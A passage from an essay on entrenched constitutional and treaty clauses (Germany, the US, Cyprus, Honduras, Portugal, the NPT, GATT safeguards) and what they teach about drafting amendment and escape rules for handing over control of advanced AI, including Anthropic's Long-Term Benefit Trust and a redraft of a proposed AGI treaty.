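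In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and phone calls. The authorities could now tap a phone to protect the state without ever informing the person tapped, and a panel appointed by parliament would check the tapping instead of a court. The Hesse state government and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged the amendment before the Federal Constitutional Court (1970), which upheld it by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) stops parliament from abandoning the protected principles but lets it modify how they work for good reasons. As the European Court of Human Rights later recounted in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the Court struck down only a part of the wiretapping law that barred informing people even when doing so could no longer harm the investigation.

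Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) dissented. They thought the amendment plainly allowed permanent secrecy, and that the majority had upheld it by misreading its wording. According to the German newspaper Jungle World, they were the first judges of the Court to use a new right to publish a dissent. Fabian von Schlabrendorff was one of the few conspirators to survive the 1944 plot to kill Hitler.

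The same disagreement returned in 2004. Parliament had amended Article 13, on the privacy of the home, so that police could bug a home where they expected to find someone suspected of a particularly serious crime. Three judges normally had to approve the surveillance, for a limited time. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment. It called Article 79(3) an exceptional provision that judges must interpret narrowly. But it also held that the state may never record the core of private life, such as intimate talk with family, however serious the crime. The Court found that the law implementing the amendment didn't protect this core well enough and gave parliament until June 2005 to fix it.

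Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, thought the amendment itself was void. They argued that police can't tell whether a conversation is intimate until they have listened to it, so they would always intrude on the core of private life before they knew to stop. They also argued that Article 79(3) exists to prevent a gradual erosion of rights. If the Court repairs each bad amendment by reading limits into it, parliament can keep passing them.

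The Court read the same clause much more broadly in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers. It allowed Germany to ratify the treaty once parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions. But it also held that German institutions may not take the country into a European federal state, because only the German people can give up the country's sovereignty. Article 79(3) doesn't mention sovereignty, and the Court derived the limit mainly from the principle of democracy, which the article protects.

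Over four decades, the clause let parliament limit the privacy of phone calls and homes, but prevented it from merging the country into a larger one. The wording of Article 79(3) doesn't obviously lead to either result. Other courts have created eternity clauses where the drafters wrote none. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* gives the example of India, whose Supreme Court forbids amendments to the constitution's "basic structure" and decides case by case what that includes. Drafters who lock in a principle therefore give a lot of power to whoever interprets it.

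Under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The drafters expected this to happen at reunification, but in 1990 East Germany joined West Germany under the existing constitution, and parliament kept Article 146 with new wording. The eternity clause binds parliament, but in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the people would still have to respect dignity, freedom and equality if they wrote a new constitution.

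This would be hard to copy in a handover treaty. The German people are a defined group with an established way to vote, but humanity has no equivalent procedure. Unless the treaty named a body with the right to replace it, an AI enforcer might treat a new treaty signed by every country as an attempt to evade the old one.

### The United States: a lock that expired

At the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states wouldn't join a union that could ban the import of slaves. A committee proposed to protect the trade until 1800. The convention extended this to 1808, although James Madison objected that twenty more years of imports would do all the mischief anyone could fear. John Rutledge of South Carolina then refused to accept an amendment procedure that other states could use to undo the bargain. Article V therefore barred any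 amendment before 1808 to the clause on slave imports. It gave the same protection to a clause that required direct taxes to be proportional to each state's population, with enslaved people counted as three-fifths.

The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, but did not require a ban after that. Individual states could ban imports at any time, and by 1798 all of them had, but South Carolina reopened the trade at the end of 1803. In March 1807 Congress passed a national ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

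SlaveVoyages, a database compiled largely from shipping records, estimates that ships from Africa landed almost 390,000 captives in mainland North America over the whole history of the trade. Roughly 100,000 of them arrived in the twenty years that the clause covered, most after 1800. Charleston's customs records show about 39,000 arrivals in the last four years, as merchants hurried to buy before the deadline. A holder of advanced AI might do the same. If the treaty let it build military systems until the due date, it would have a reason to build the most in the final year.

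Some supporters of the Constitution hoped the expiry date would lead to the end of slavery. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that the clause laid the foundation for banishing slavery from the country. But the number of enslaved people grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost 4 million in 1860, because the ban on imports did not stop the trade inside the country. Congress passed the ban easily, partly because many slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland expected it to raise the price of the people they already held. The Constitution had prevented Congress from banning imports for twenty years, but the decision after that depended on who had the votes.

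The tax clause lost its protection on the same day, but no amendment changed it until 1913, when the Sixteenth Amendment exempted income taxes from it. A clause that is no longer locked stays in force until enough people agree to change it.

Article V also provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and this protection never expires. The convention added the guarantee two days before it finished, because small states feared that three-quarters of the others might one day combine against them. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware and the same number of senators. In the 2020 census California had 69 times as many people as Wyoming.

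The guarantee of equal votes in the Senate doesn't protect itself from amendment, so three-quarters of the states may be able to repeal it and then change the Senate. They may also be able to leave every state its two senators and transfer the Senate's powers to the House of Representatives. Courts have never had to rule on either method, and ordinary amendment is hard enough to make the guarantee almost unnecessary. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* divides the Constitution's history into thirds and counts fifteen amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the last. The equal vote has outlasted the circumstances that produced it without destroying the country, though voters in large states have less and less reason to think it fair. The small states also demanded it in return for signing, and handover drafters may face similar demands.

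In 1861, after seven slave states had declared that they were leaving the Union, Congress tried to protect slavery in the states permanently. It passed the Corwin amendment, which would have forbidden any future amendment giving Congress power to abolish or interfere with slavery there. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express and irrevocable". The war began five weeks later, only a handful of states ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

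With the Corwin amendment, respectable people hoping to prevent a war came close to permanently protecting slavery, one of the worst features of their society. Because the amendment didn't forbid its own repeal, it could still have been repealed and slavery then abolished. An AI enforcer ordered to protect the substance of the bargain might have blocked both steps.

### Cyprus: locked shares

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960 under a constitution that its people had never voted on. Greece and Turkey had agreed its main points in Zurich the year before. About 77% of the islanders were Greek Cypriots and 18% were Turkish Cypriots. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, each with a veto over foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots were entitled to 30% of the seats in parliament, 30% of civil service posts and 40%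 of the army. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. Under Article 182, the provisions that came from the Zurich agreement could never be amended. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the settlement, and each had the right to act alone to restore it.

The arrangement worked badly from the start. Turkish Cypriot members of parliament complained that the government was slow to apply the quotas and set up the separate town councils they had been promised, and in 1961 they used their separate majority to block tax legislation. On 30 November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen changes. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, and cut the Turkish Cypriot quotas to match their share of the population. Several of them contradicted articles that nobody could lawfully amend. Turkey rejected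 the proposals, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government, which their leaders said had driven them out. In 1974, after a coup organised by Greece's military rulers, Turkey invaded, citing its rights as a guarantor, and the island is still divided.

The lock was not the only cause. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and both communities had armed groups. The majority would probably have amended the constitution at once if it could, and Turkish Cypriots would never have accepted the changes. But the lock made every complaint about the quotas an attack on the settlement. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019), recalling the saying that what doesn't bend often breaks, weigh the need for fixed constitutional rules against the need to adapt them.

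The equivalent mistake in a handover would be to require every bloc on the recipients' council to approve the budget for guarding the weights, under voting rules that nobody can change. One angry bloc could then leave the weights unguarded, and a guarantor could use the crisis as a reason to take control.

### Honduras: a lock that punished proposals

The 1982 constitution of Honduras barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. Under Article 239, any official who proposed changing the ban, or supported such a proposal, would immediately lose their post and could hold no public office for ten years. Article 374 forbade amendments to the ban and to Article 374 itself. This prevented legislators from first repealing the protection and then changing the ban, a route the American clauses do not rule out.

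In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a non-binding poll on whether to hold a vote that November on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Opponents said he was seeking another term, which he denied. The courts ruled the poll illegal, but Zelaya went ahead anyway. On 28 June, the day of the poll, soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress chose a replacement, and the Organization of American States suspended Honduras over the coup.

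Six years later, in April 2015, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set aside the ban on re-election and the penalty for questioning it, ruling that they violated human rights such as freedom of expression. Congress had dismissed and replaced four of the chamber's five judges in December 2012, when Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress. By 2015 Hernández was president of Honduras. He ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election. The UN human rights office reported that more than 20 people died in the protests that followed.

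Of these locks, the ban on re-election is the closest to a power holder's promise to leave, and it failed in two ways. People who said they were defending it used soldiers to remove an elected president, and a later president got around it with the help of friendly judges. The ban's text protected it from change, but the judges declared it inapplicable.

The penalty for proposing a change was a separate mistake, because it made honest discussion of the rule dangerous. Drafters should ensure that an AI enforcer reacts only to a breach of the terms, not to a speech, a study or a vote about changing them. Otherwise nobody could safely report that the terms were out of date.

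### Portugal: a lock that parliament removed

Portugal adopted its 1976 constitution two years after a revolution overthrew its dictatorship. Article 290 listed fifteen things that no amendment could change. Most were ordinary features of a democracy, but the list also included collective ownership of land, natural resources and the main means of production, and democratic planning of the economy.

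The economic items soon became a burden. Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986, and both of its largest parties wanted to sell state companies. In 1989 parliament changed the list of unamendable principles with the two-thirds majority normally required for constitutional amendments. The new list protected the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership within a mixed economy, instead of collective ownership.

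Portugal could do this because Article 290 didn't protect itself. Roznai (2014) notes that this is true of most unamendable provisions, and that in practice politicians can amend them. The change did little obvious harm and spared the country a crisis over an economic programme that most voters no longer wanted. But the same two-thirds majority could have removed the protection for free elections, which was in the same list. Drafters who want economic terms to be removable in this way shouldn't protect them by the same rule as the duty to hand over power.

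### How often locks work

Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examines the decisions of every constitutional and supreme court in Europe from 1945 to 2016. "Militant democracy" is the idea that a democracy may restrict those who would use its own procedures to abolish it. Hein found 114 relevant decisions, and in 28 of them the judges struck down an amendment because of a clause that made part of the constitution unamendable or especially hard to amend. Most of these cases came from Central and Eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Hein judges that only about a third of the 28 rulings protected essentials such as democracy or human rights, and that the majority restricted legitimate self-government. He concludes that these clauses are not an effective way to defend democracy.

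Such a count depends on contested judgements. In 2008, for example, Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled an amendment, passed with 411 of 550 votes, that would have let women wear headscarves at universities. The judges thought it violated secularism, which the Turkish constitution makes unamendable. People would disagree about whether this ruling defended an essential principle or insulted the voters.

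Court decisions also don't show how many bad amendments politicians never proposed because they expected to lose. They leave out cases in which a government was strong enough to choose the judges or, like Hungary's in 2011, to write a new constitution. Both gaps would be large in a handover, because the clause would be most useful if it deterred the holder from trying and least useful if the holder already controlled the judge.

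In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton applied a statistical model of survival to more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789 to estimate what affects the risk that a country will replace its constitution in a given year. Half of the constitutions lasted no more than about 19 years. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer, up to a point, probably because people who can't amend a constitution to fix its problems eventually replace it. Constitutions also tended to last longer if more groups had helped to write them or if they went into more detail.

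Flexibility may not have been the cause; countries with calm politics may find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it. Flexibility is also hard to measure, because identical rules can produce frequent amendments in one country and none in another. Ginsburg and Melton later argued, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, that a country's habits of amendment are a better predictor than its formal rule of how often it will amend its constitution. A new council of AI recipients would have no such habits, so the rule itself might matter more.

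### Should the dead bind the living?

On 6 September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind later ones. Jefferson calculated from French mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in a little under 19 years, after which most people living under a law would never have had a say in it. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer was an act of force and not of right. By coincidence, the median lifespan of constitutions has also been about 19 years.

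Jefferson also argued that a law that expires unless people renew it leaves later generations freer than a law that lasts until they repeal it. He thought the power of repeal would be enough if a majority could always get its way fairly, but factions and bribery prevent that. The American tax clause went unamended for a century after its lock expired, which suggests that he was right about how much the starting position matters.

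Madison replied in February 1790 with several objections. Some acts of one generation, such as borrowing to repel an invader, benefit the next, which can fairly inherit the debt. If all laws lapsed together, there might be a period without government, and people would fight over what should follow. Property would lose value as each expiry date approached. Madison also thought that people who live under a law without trying to repeal it have tacitly accepted it. Without this assumption, majority rule would have no authority over anyone born after its adoption.

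Eternity clauses are harder to defend by appeal to tacit consent, because people can't show their disagreement by repealing them. Roznai's *Necrocracy or Democracy?* defends them by distinguishing parliament's limited power to amend a constitution, which the constitution itself grants, from the people's original power to make a new one. An eternity clause restrains the parliament but not the people, which answers much of the objection. This defence works for Germany, where Article 146 recognises the people's power. It is weaker for Cyprus, whose people didn't write the first constitution and had no agreed way to write a second.

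Another reply is that some locks protect later generations' freedom to choose. A clause that forbids abolishing elections removes one option but keeps many others open, while a clause that fixes land ownership or the number of seats removes options and protects few in return. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* similarly makes a lock's legitimacy depend on its content.

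In a handover, the objection is weakest against the duty to leave. Many of the people who made the promise will probably still be among those holding power, so after five years a living party would be keeping its own word, not that of the dead. The objection is stronger against fixed shares, which would bind people who had no part in the talks. Those people could become a majority much faster than Jefferson's tables suggest. If digital citizens doubled a country's population every year, as in the earlier example, half of its members after one year would have had no say in the terms. Drafters in the 2020s are poorly placed to decide permanently whether such citizens deserve a say.

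### Principles, schedules and shares

The cases only partly support the common advice to lock principles and leave schedules and shares open. The reason given for this advice is that principles go out of date more slowly.

| Lock | What it protected | For how long | Who interprets it | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Article 79(3) | Dignity, democracy, federalism, the rule of law | No limit | Constitutional Court | New constitution adopted by the people | In force, with narrow and broad readings |
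| US, slave imports and direct taxes | Two clauses of the Constitution | Until 1808 | Congress, in practice | Expiry | Kept; roughly 100,000 people imported |
| US, Senate | Equal votes for states | No limit | No ruling so far | Consent of the state, or perhaps repeal of the lock | In force; population gap up from 13 to 69 times |
| US, Corwin amendment | Slavery in the states | No limit | Never in force | Perhaps repeal of the lock | Too few states ratified it |
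| Cyprus | Power-sharing and quotas | No limit | A court with a neutral president, and three guarantor states | None | Breakdown after three years |
| Honduras | Ban on presidential re-election | No limit | Supreme Court | None | Coup in 2009; set aside by judges in 2015 |
| Portugal | Collective ownership, among other things | No limit | Parliament, in practice | Amendment of the lock | Replaced in 1989 |

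The experiences of Germany and Cyprus fit the advice well. Germany's principles have lasted 77 years, including through reunification, while Cyprus's quotas lasted three. Norway's experience fits too, because its constitution has forbidden amendments that contradict its principles or alter its spirit since 1814, and parliament has amended it hundreds of times without a serious dispute about the ban.

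But collective ownership was also a principle, and it was out of date within thirteen years because it came from one side's political programme. The American schedule did what its drafters had agreed, but what it protected was harmful, and an indefinite lock would have done more harm. Comparing Germany with Cyprus isn't a fair test of principles against shares either, because West Germany was growing rich under a constitution that nearly all its parties accepted, while Cyprus had two armed, hostile communities and three foreign guarantors.

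Principles do less harm partly because they bind less. Germany's Constitutional Court could uphold two doubtful amendments because "human dignity" is open to interpretation. A drafter can't count on that flexibility if an AI enforces the principle. The AI would either apply one fixed interpretation, including any mistakes its trainers made, or have as much discretion as the Court without the Court's published reasons and dissents.

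Whether a locked term has a lawful way out seems to matter at least as much as what kind of term it is. Germany and Portugal had a way out, and the American import clause expired, and none of the three led to violence over the locked term itself. Cyprus and Honduras had no lawful way out, and in both countries somebody used force. The Senate fits this pattern less well, because its ways out are mostly theoretical and it has still caused no breakdown. Seven cases, chosen because they are well known, can't prove much, but the pattern agrees with the survival data and with the economists' reasons for allowing exceptions to strict promises.

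Locks also differ in whether they forbid a single act or require ongoing cooperation. France has forbidden the return of the monarchy since 1884, and the ban requires no action unless someone tries to restore a king. The rules in Cyprus required hostile parties to agree on taxes every year. The best candidates for permanent protection in a handover are therefore a few prohibitions, such as bans on the holder staying past the final date and on any recipient rebuilding the monopoly. Honduras shows that even a simple prohibition fails if the party it restrains can choose the judges.

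Recipients may refuse to sign unless the treaty protects their shares too. The American import clause protected something evil, but drafters could copy its form, a lock that lasts long enough to reassure the weaker parties and then lapses. A small country might accept three years of protection for its vote if it knew what would follow. The drafters should write those later terms at the same time, for example equal votes unless the recipients agree otherwise. If they only let the lock lapse, the old shares may last as long as the American tax clause did, because nobody has the votes to replace them.

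## Writing the amendment rule and the escape clause

A locked term needs a lawful way out, which can be an amendment rule or an escape clause. An amendment rule lets the parties change the terms for everyone from then on. An escape clause lets somebody suspend or delay a duty in stated circumstances without changing the terms. If a treaty divides control by chip production and chips stop mattering, the parties need an amendment, because waiting won't make the shares sensible again. If an earthquake cuts the power to the recipient's data centre a week before the due date, the parties need to suspend the duty for a few weeks.

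An amendment rule and an escape clause are poor substitutes for each other. Parties who can't agree to amend a bad handover date may keep suspending it, which leaves the current holder in power each time. If the treaty has no escape clause, the parties may rewrite it during a crisis, and the rules they write in a panic stay in force until somebody has the votes to change them back.

For both the amendment rule and the escape clause, drafters have to settle who may act, by what vote, after what delay, on what evidence, for how long and what they must give up in return. Amendments last, so they should need broad agreement and a slow procedure that gives opponents time to organise. They need little proof, because parties may change their minds about what they want. A suspension has to come quickly, so a small panel should be able to grant it. But whoever asks for a delay usually gains from it,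 so the panel should require proof, set an end date and make that party give something up in return. Many treaties also let a party withdraw, which leaves the terms in force for everyone else. A holder of power should not have that right, because withdrawing would release it from its promise to give up power.

### When circumstances change

Countries that sign a treaty with no exit clause can still try to use Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. The article lets a party end or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A party can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach, or use the article to escape a treaty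 that fixes a border.

Courts hardly ever accept the argument that changed circumstances release a state from a treaty. In 1961 Iceland agreed that the International Court of Justice could settle disputes with Britain over its fishing limits. It later argued that changes in fishing and in the law of the sea had released it from the agreement, but the court disagreed in 1973. In 1977 Hungary promised Czechoslovakia to help build dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992, citing the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new knowledge about the environment. In 1997 the court held that these changes were not enough, and that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties should apply only in exceptional cases. The argument had one of its few successes in 1998, when the European Court of Justice let stand the European Communities'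 suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which had been breaking up in a war.

Anyone who invoked Article 62 against a handover treaty would probably lose, because the signatories expected AI to transform the world and signed for that reason. The case might also take years, as Hungary's did. But drafters can copy Article 62's rule that nobody may benefit from a crisis of their own making. A written record of the assumptions behind each trigger would also help, because a judge could rely on it instead of the parties' later accounts of what had mattered to them.

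### Leaving on notice

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article X, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Nobody has to accept the description, so the country that wants to leave decides for itself whether its reasons qualify.

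North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, while international inspectors were pressing to see two sites where they suspected it had hidden nuclear waste, it gave notice that it would withdraw, blaming a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and accusing the inspectors of bias. After talks with the Americans, it suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, as a later deal with the United States was collapsing, North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice, and the other members have never agreed whether North Korea left lawfully. The Security Council took no action that year. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

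A notice period helps only if the other parties have a plan for using the time. When North Korea gave notice in 1993, they used the period to start talks, but in 2003 they had only one day. North Korea also kept the nuclear material and skills it had acquired as a member. A handover treaty should therefore specify what a departing member has to return, which duties outlast its membership, and whether a member that cancels its notice must serve the full period again if it later decides to leave.

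Article X was not obviously a mistake, though. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which has about 190 members, and some of the others might not have joined without the right to leave.

The same article gave members a chance to end or renew the treaty. After 25 years, a majority could extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons could use this choice to press the nuclear powers, which wanted the treaty to last, to keep their promise to work towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote, in return for promises that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests. Governments completed the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. Regular renewal gives the weaker parties leverage, but they can lose it in a single meeting by agreeing to an indefinite extension.

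### Paying to escape

Trade agreements contain the escape clauses with the longest record of use. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed in 1947 to lower barriers to imports, lets a country temporarily restore a barrier under Article XIX if unforeseen developments, together with its own concessions, have caused a surge of imports that seriously injures its producers. The country must notify and consult the exporting countries, which may withdraw concessions of equal value if they can't reach an agreement with it. A 1994 agreement limits these restored barriers, called safeguards, to four years, or eight with an extension, and requires the country to ease them over time. After a safeguard ends, the country generally can't impose another on the same product for as long as the first one lasted.

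Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explain the logic of escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments can't predict when an industry at home will demand protection. Under a rigid agreement, a government under heavy pressure would break it, and cooperation could collapse. If the government can instead accept a penalty and deviate temporarily, it has a reason to return to the agreement, and accepting the penalty shows its partners that it intends to. Like the penalty for overruling a central banker, this one must be high enough to deter use in ordinary years, but it must also be low enough that governments would rather accept it than break the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that these clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting.

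The American steel tariffs of 2002 show how the threat of retaliation can limit the use of an escape clause. In March of that year, President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel, for a planned three years. Judges at the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted them in December. But when the penalty for using the clause seems too high, governments restrict trade by other means. In 1981, the United States got Japan to limit its car exports under a nominally voluntary deal, and other governments made many similar deals until the 1994 Agreement on Safeguards banned them.

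Rosendorff and Milner assume that the parties will still need each other next year. A government that restricts steel imports still wants to sell aircraft abroad. A holder that used a delay to get beyond everyone's reach would have no reason to return to the agreement, and a fine it could pay out of a month's profits wouldn't give it one. The penalty for delaying a handover should therefore be a loss of power. If every suspension permanently put a tenth of the holder's computing power under the recipient's command, a holder that kept asking for delays would gradually give up control.

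### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tried an amendment rule that becomes stricter as its technology becomes more powerful. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders' profits. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which is worth almost nothing but lets them elect directors.

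The trust acquired its power to choose directors in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. This may be the closest thing to a scheduled handover that an AI company has carried out, although the trustees received only the power to choose directors, not to run the company.

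The lawyers wrote three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, as a "failsafe" in case the trustees went wrong. The required supermajority would grow over time, because people would have more experience of the trust and would need a firmer commitment as the technology advanced.

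That schedule makes sense for an untested institution, which is most likely to contain mistakes at the start. It would suit a handover less well if technology changed faster than people gained experience, because the rule would be hardest to change when it was most out of date. Morley and his co-authors also gave no percentages, so outsiders couldn't judge how hard an override would be.

For the next three years, outsiders had only parts of the documents to work from. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* interpreted an earlier charter to mean that Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it. That charter also required only five days' notice to the trust before a transfer of stock carrying half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the same forum dated 7 October 2026, reported that the charter then in force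 contained no stockholder override and inferred that one must be in the unpublished trust agreement. By then the trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since a resignation in May, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, short of a majority. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The front pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirm that the trust elects and removes a majority of the board. They also describe a single new Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share. Employees receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. The front pages don't state how large a vote can overrule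 the trust, so a reader would have to check the trust agreement, which Anthropic published as an exhibit.

That agreement also sets a threshold for outside investors to enforce the trust, as opposed to overriding it. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, investors who go to court to enforce its terms must hold at least 10% of the voting shares, excluding those of the trustees and the founders, for a year beforehand and throughout the case. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a stake of that size could cost something like $150 billion. Few outsiders will ever be able to enforce the trust, but the trustees, the company and the founders can each do so separately.

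The most important change is in who can override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. In 2023 the lawyers had presented the override as protection for stockholders. If Mowshowitz is right, the arrangement now resembles a handover that the holder of power and its staff can cancel. The employees are a check on the founders, but a company that replaced most of its staff with AI systems would lose that check.

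Formal rules can also matter less than who is willing to walk out. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees had this power even though no amendment rule gave it to them. To work out who can override a recipient of power, a drafter has to consider who the recipient can't do without, as well as who has a vote.

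Anthropic's filing includes a useful rule that lets the company make decisions even when its founders are split. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes generally follow the proportions in which ordinary Class A stockholders vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

### Who has two-thirds?

MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project, which Forethought published in January 2026, has a deadline and an amendment rule but no escape clause and no right to withdraw. He meant it only as a sketch, so the gaps matter mainly because a real treaty could easily have them too.

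The draft doesn't specify what happens if the members have no definitive arrangements by the deadline, which is five years after AGI or 2045 at the latest. If the interim terms continue, as Intelsat's did, the United States keeps its majority. If they lapse, nobody has clear authority over the most powerful AI in the world.

An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, and votes follow equity. The United States has 52% and the eight other founding members have 15% between them, so together they have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train the most advanced models without permission. Later buyers, which can include companies, may purchase the last 23%. Even together, these two groups can't block an amendment that every founder supports.

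These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, but companies don't get any, and the 23% goes on sale in stages. It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing may vote, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The result depends on what the members count:

| Equity that counts | Total | United States | United States and other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
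| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founding members' only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States has two-thirds of the voting equity by itself whenever the total is 78 points or fewer. If the countries in good standing do vote, this happens when other countries have bought no more than one of the 23 points for sale. On the first day, before anyone has bought any, the United States could probably amend the treaty alone, and so postpone the deadline that ends its majority.

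If equity without votes instead stays in the total, an amendment always needs 66.7 points out of 100. If only the founders can vote, they have 67 points between them, so any founder with more than a third of a point can block every change. The eight smaller founders average nearly two points each. Depending on how "share" is defined, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone, or New Zealand could stop anyone from rewriting it.

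The draft treaty also leaves out a safeguard in MacAskill's main text, which requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. Under that rule, six of the nine members would have to agree, so the United States would need to persuade five others, regardless of how the members counted equity.

The list of major decisions causes two more problems. It includes enforcement of the treaty, so the United States could use its 52% to veto enforcement against itself. It also omits changes to the computing limit above which everyone else needs the project's permission to train a model. The draft leaves that limit to the project, so the United States could presumably change it alone with its simple majority.

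### A redraft

The following terms keep Forethought's shares and deadline. The other numbers are illustrative.

1. **Counting.** Only equity that carries a vote counts, both in the total and for or against a proposal.
2. **Amendment.** A change needs two-thirds of the votes, six of the nine founding members, and more than half of the other countries in good standing that take part. They vote twice on the same published text, at least six months apart.
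3. **The date.** Members can bring the deadline forward by the vote in paragraph 2. To put it back, they need eight founding members and three-quarters of the other countries in good standing. Changing this paragraph takes the same vote.
4. **Default.** If no definitive arrangements are in force on the date, the project becomes a caretaker. It guards and runs its existing systems but trains nothing more capable, and no country has more than 40% of the votes.
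5. **Suspension.** Any three founding members may ask an outside panel to suspend a duty in an emergency. The project may give evidence but can't make the request. The panel decides within 30 days, using evidence that it can check without the project's AI, and publishes its reasons. If it doesn't decide, the duty stands. The first suspension lasts six months at most, and each later one no more than half as long as the one before.
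6. **Price.** During a suspension the project trains no new models. Each suspension also puts a tenth of its computing power under the recipient's command for good.
7. **Self-made emergencies.** The panel must refuse a request if the project, or a member making the request, caused the emergency.
8. **Replacement.** If the panel finds that an outside interest controls the recipient, control passes to a reserve recipient on the same date.
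9. **Withdrawal.** A member may leave after a year's notice, which starts again if the member cancels it. It loses its votes, its profits and its part of the encrypted weights, and stays bound by the limit on training for five years.

The 40% in paragraph 4 comes from Intelsat's permanent agreements. If the deadline is missed, the United States loses its majority and the others lose the profits from new models, so both have a reason to meet it. Paragraph 5 follows the economists' result that a firm limit works best with an exception somebody can verify.

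The United States might not sign the redraft, because it would lose its chance of amending the treaty alone. But it would still control ordinary decisions until the date and could still block most amendments. If the other founders could get only two of these paragraphs accepted, they should probably choose the third and fourth, because without them the interim never has to end.

### Three tests

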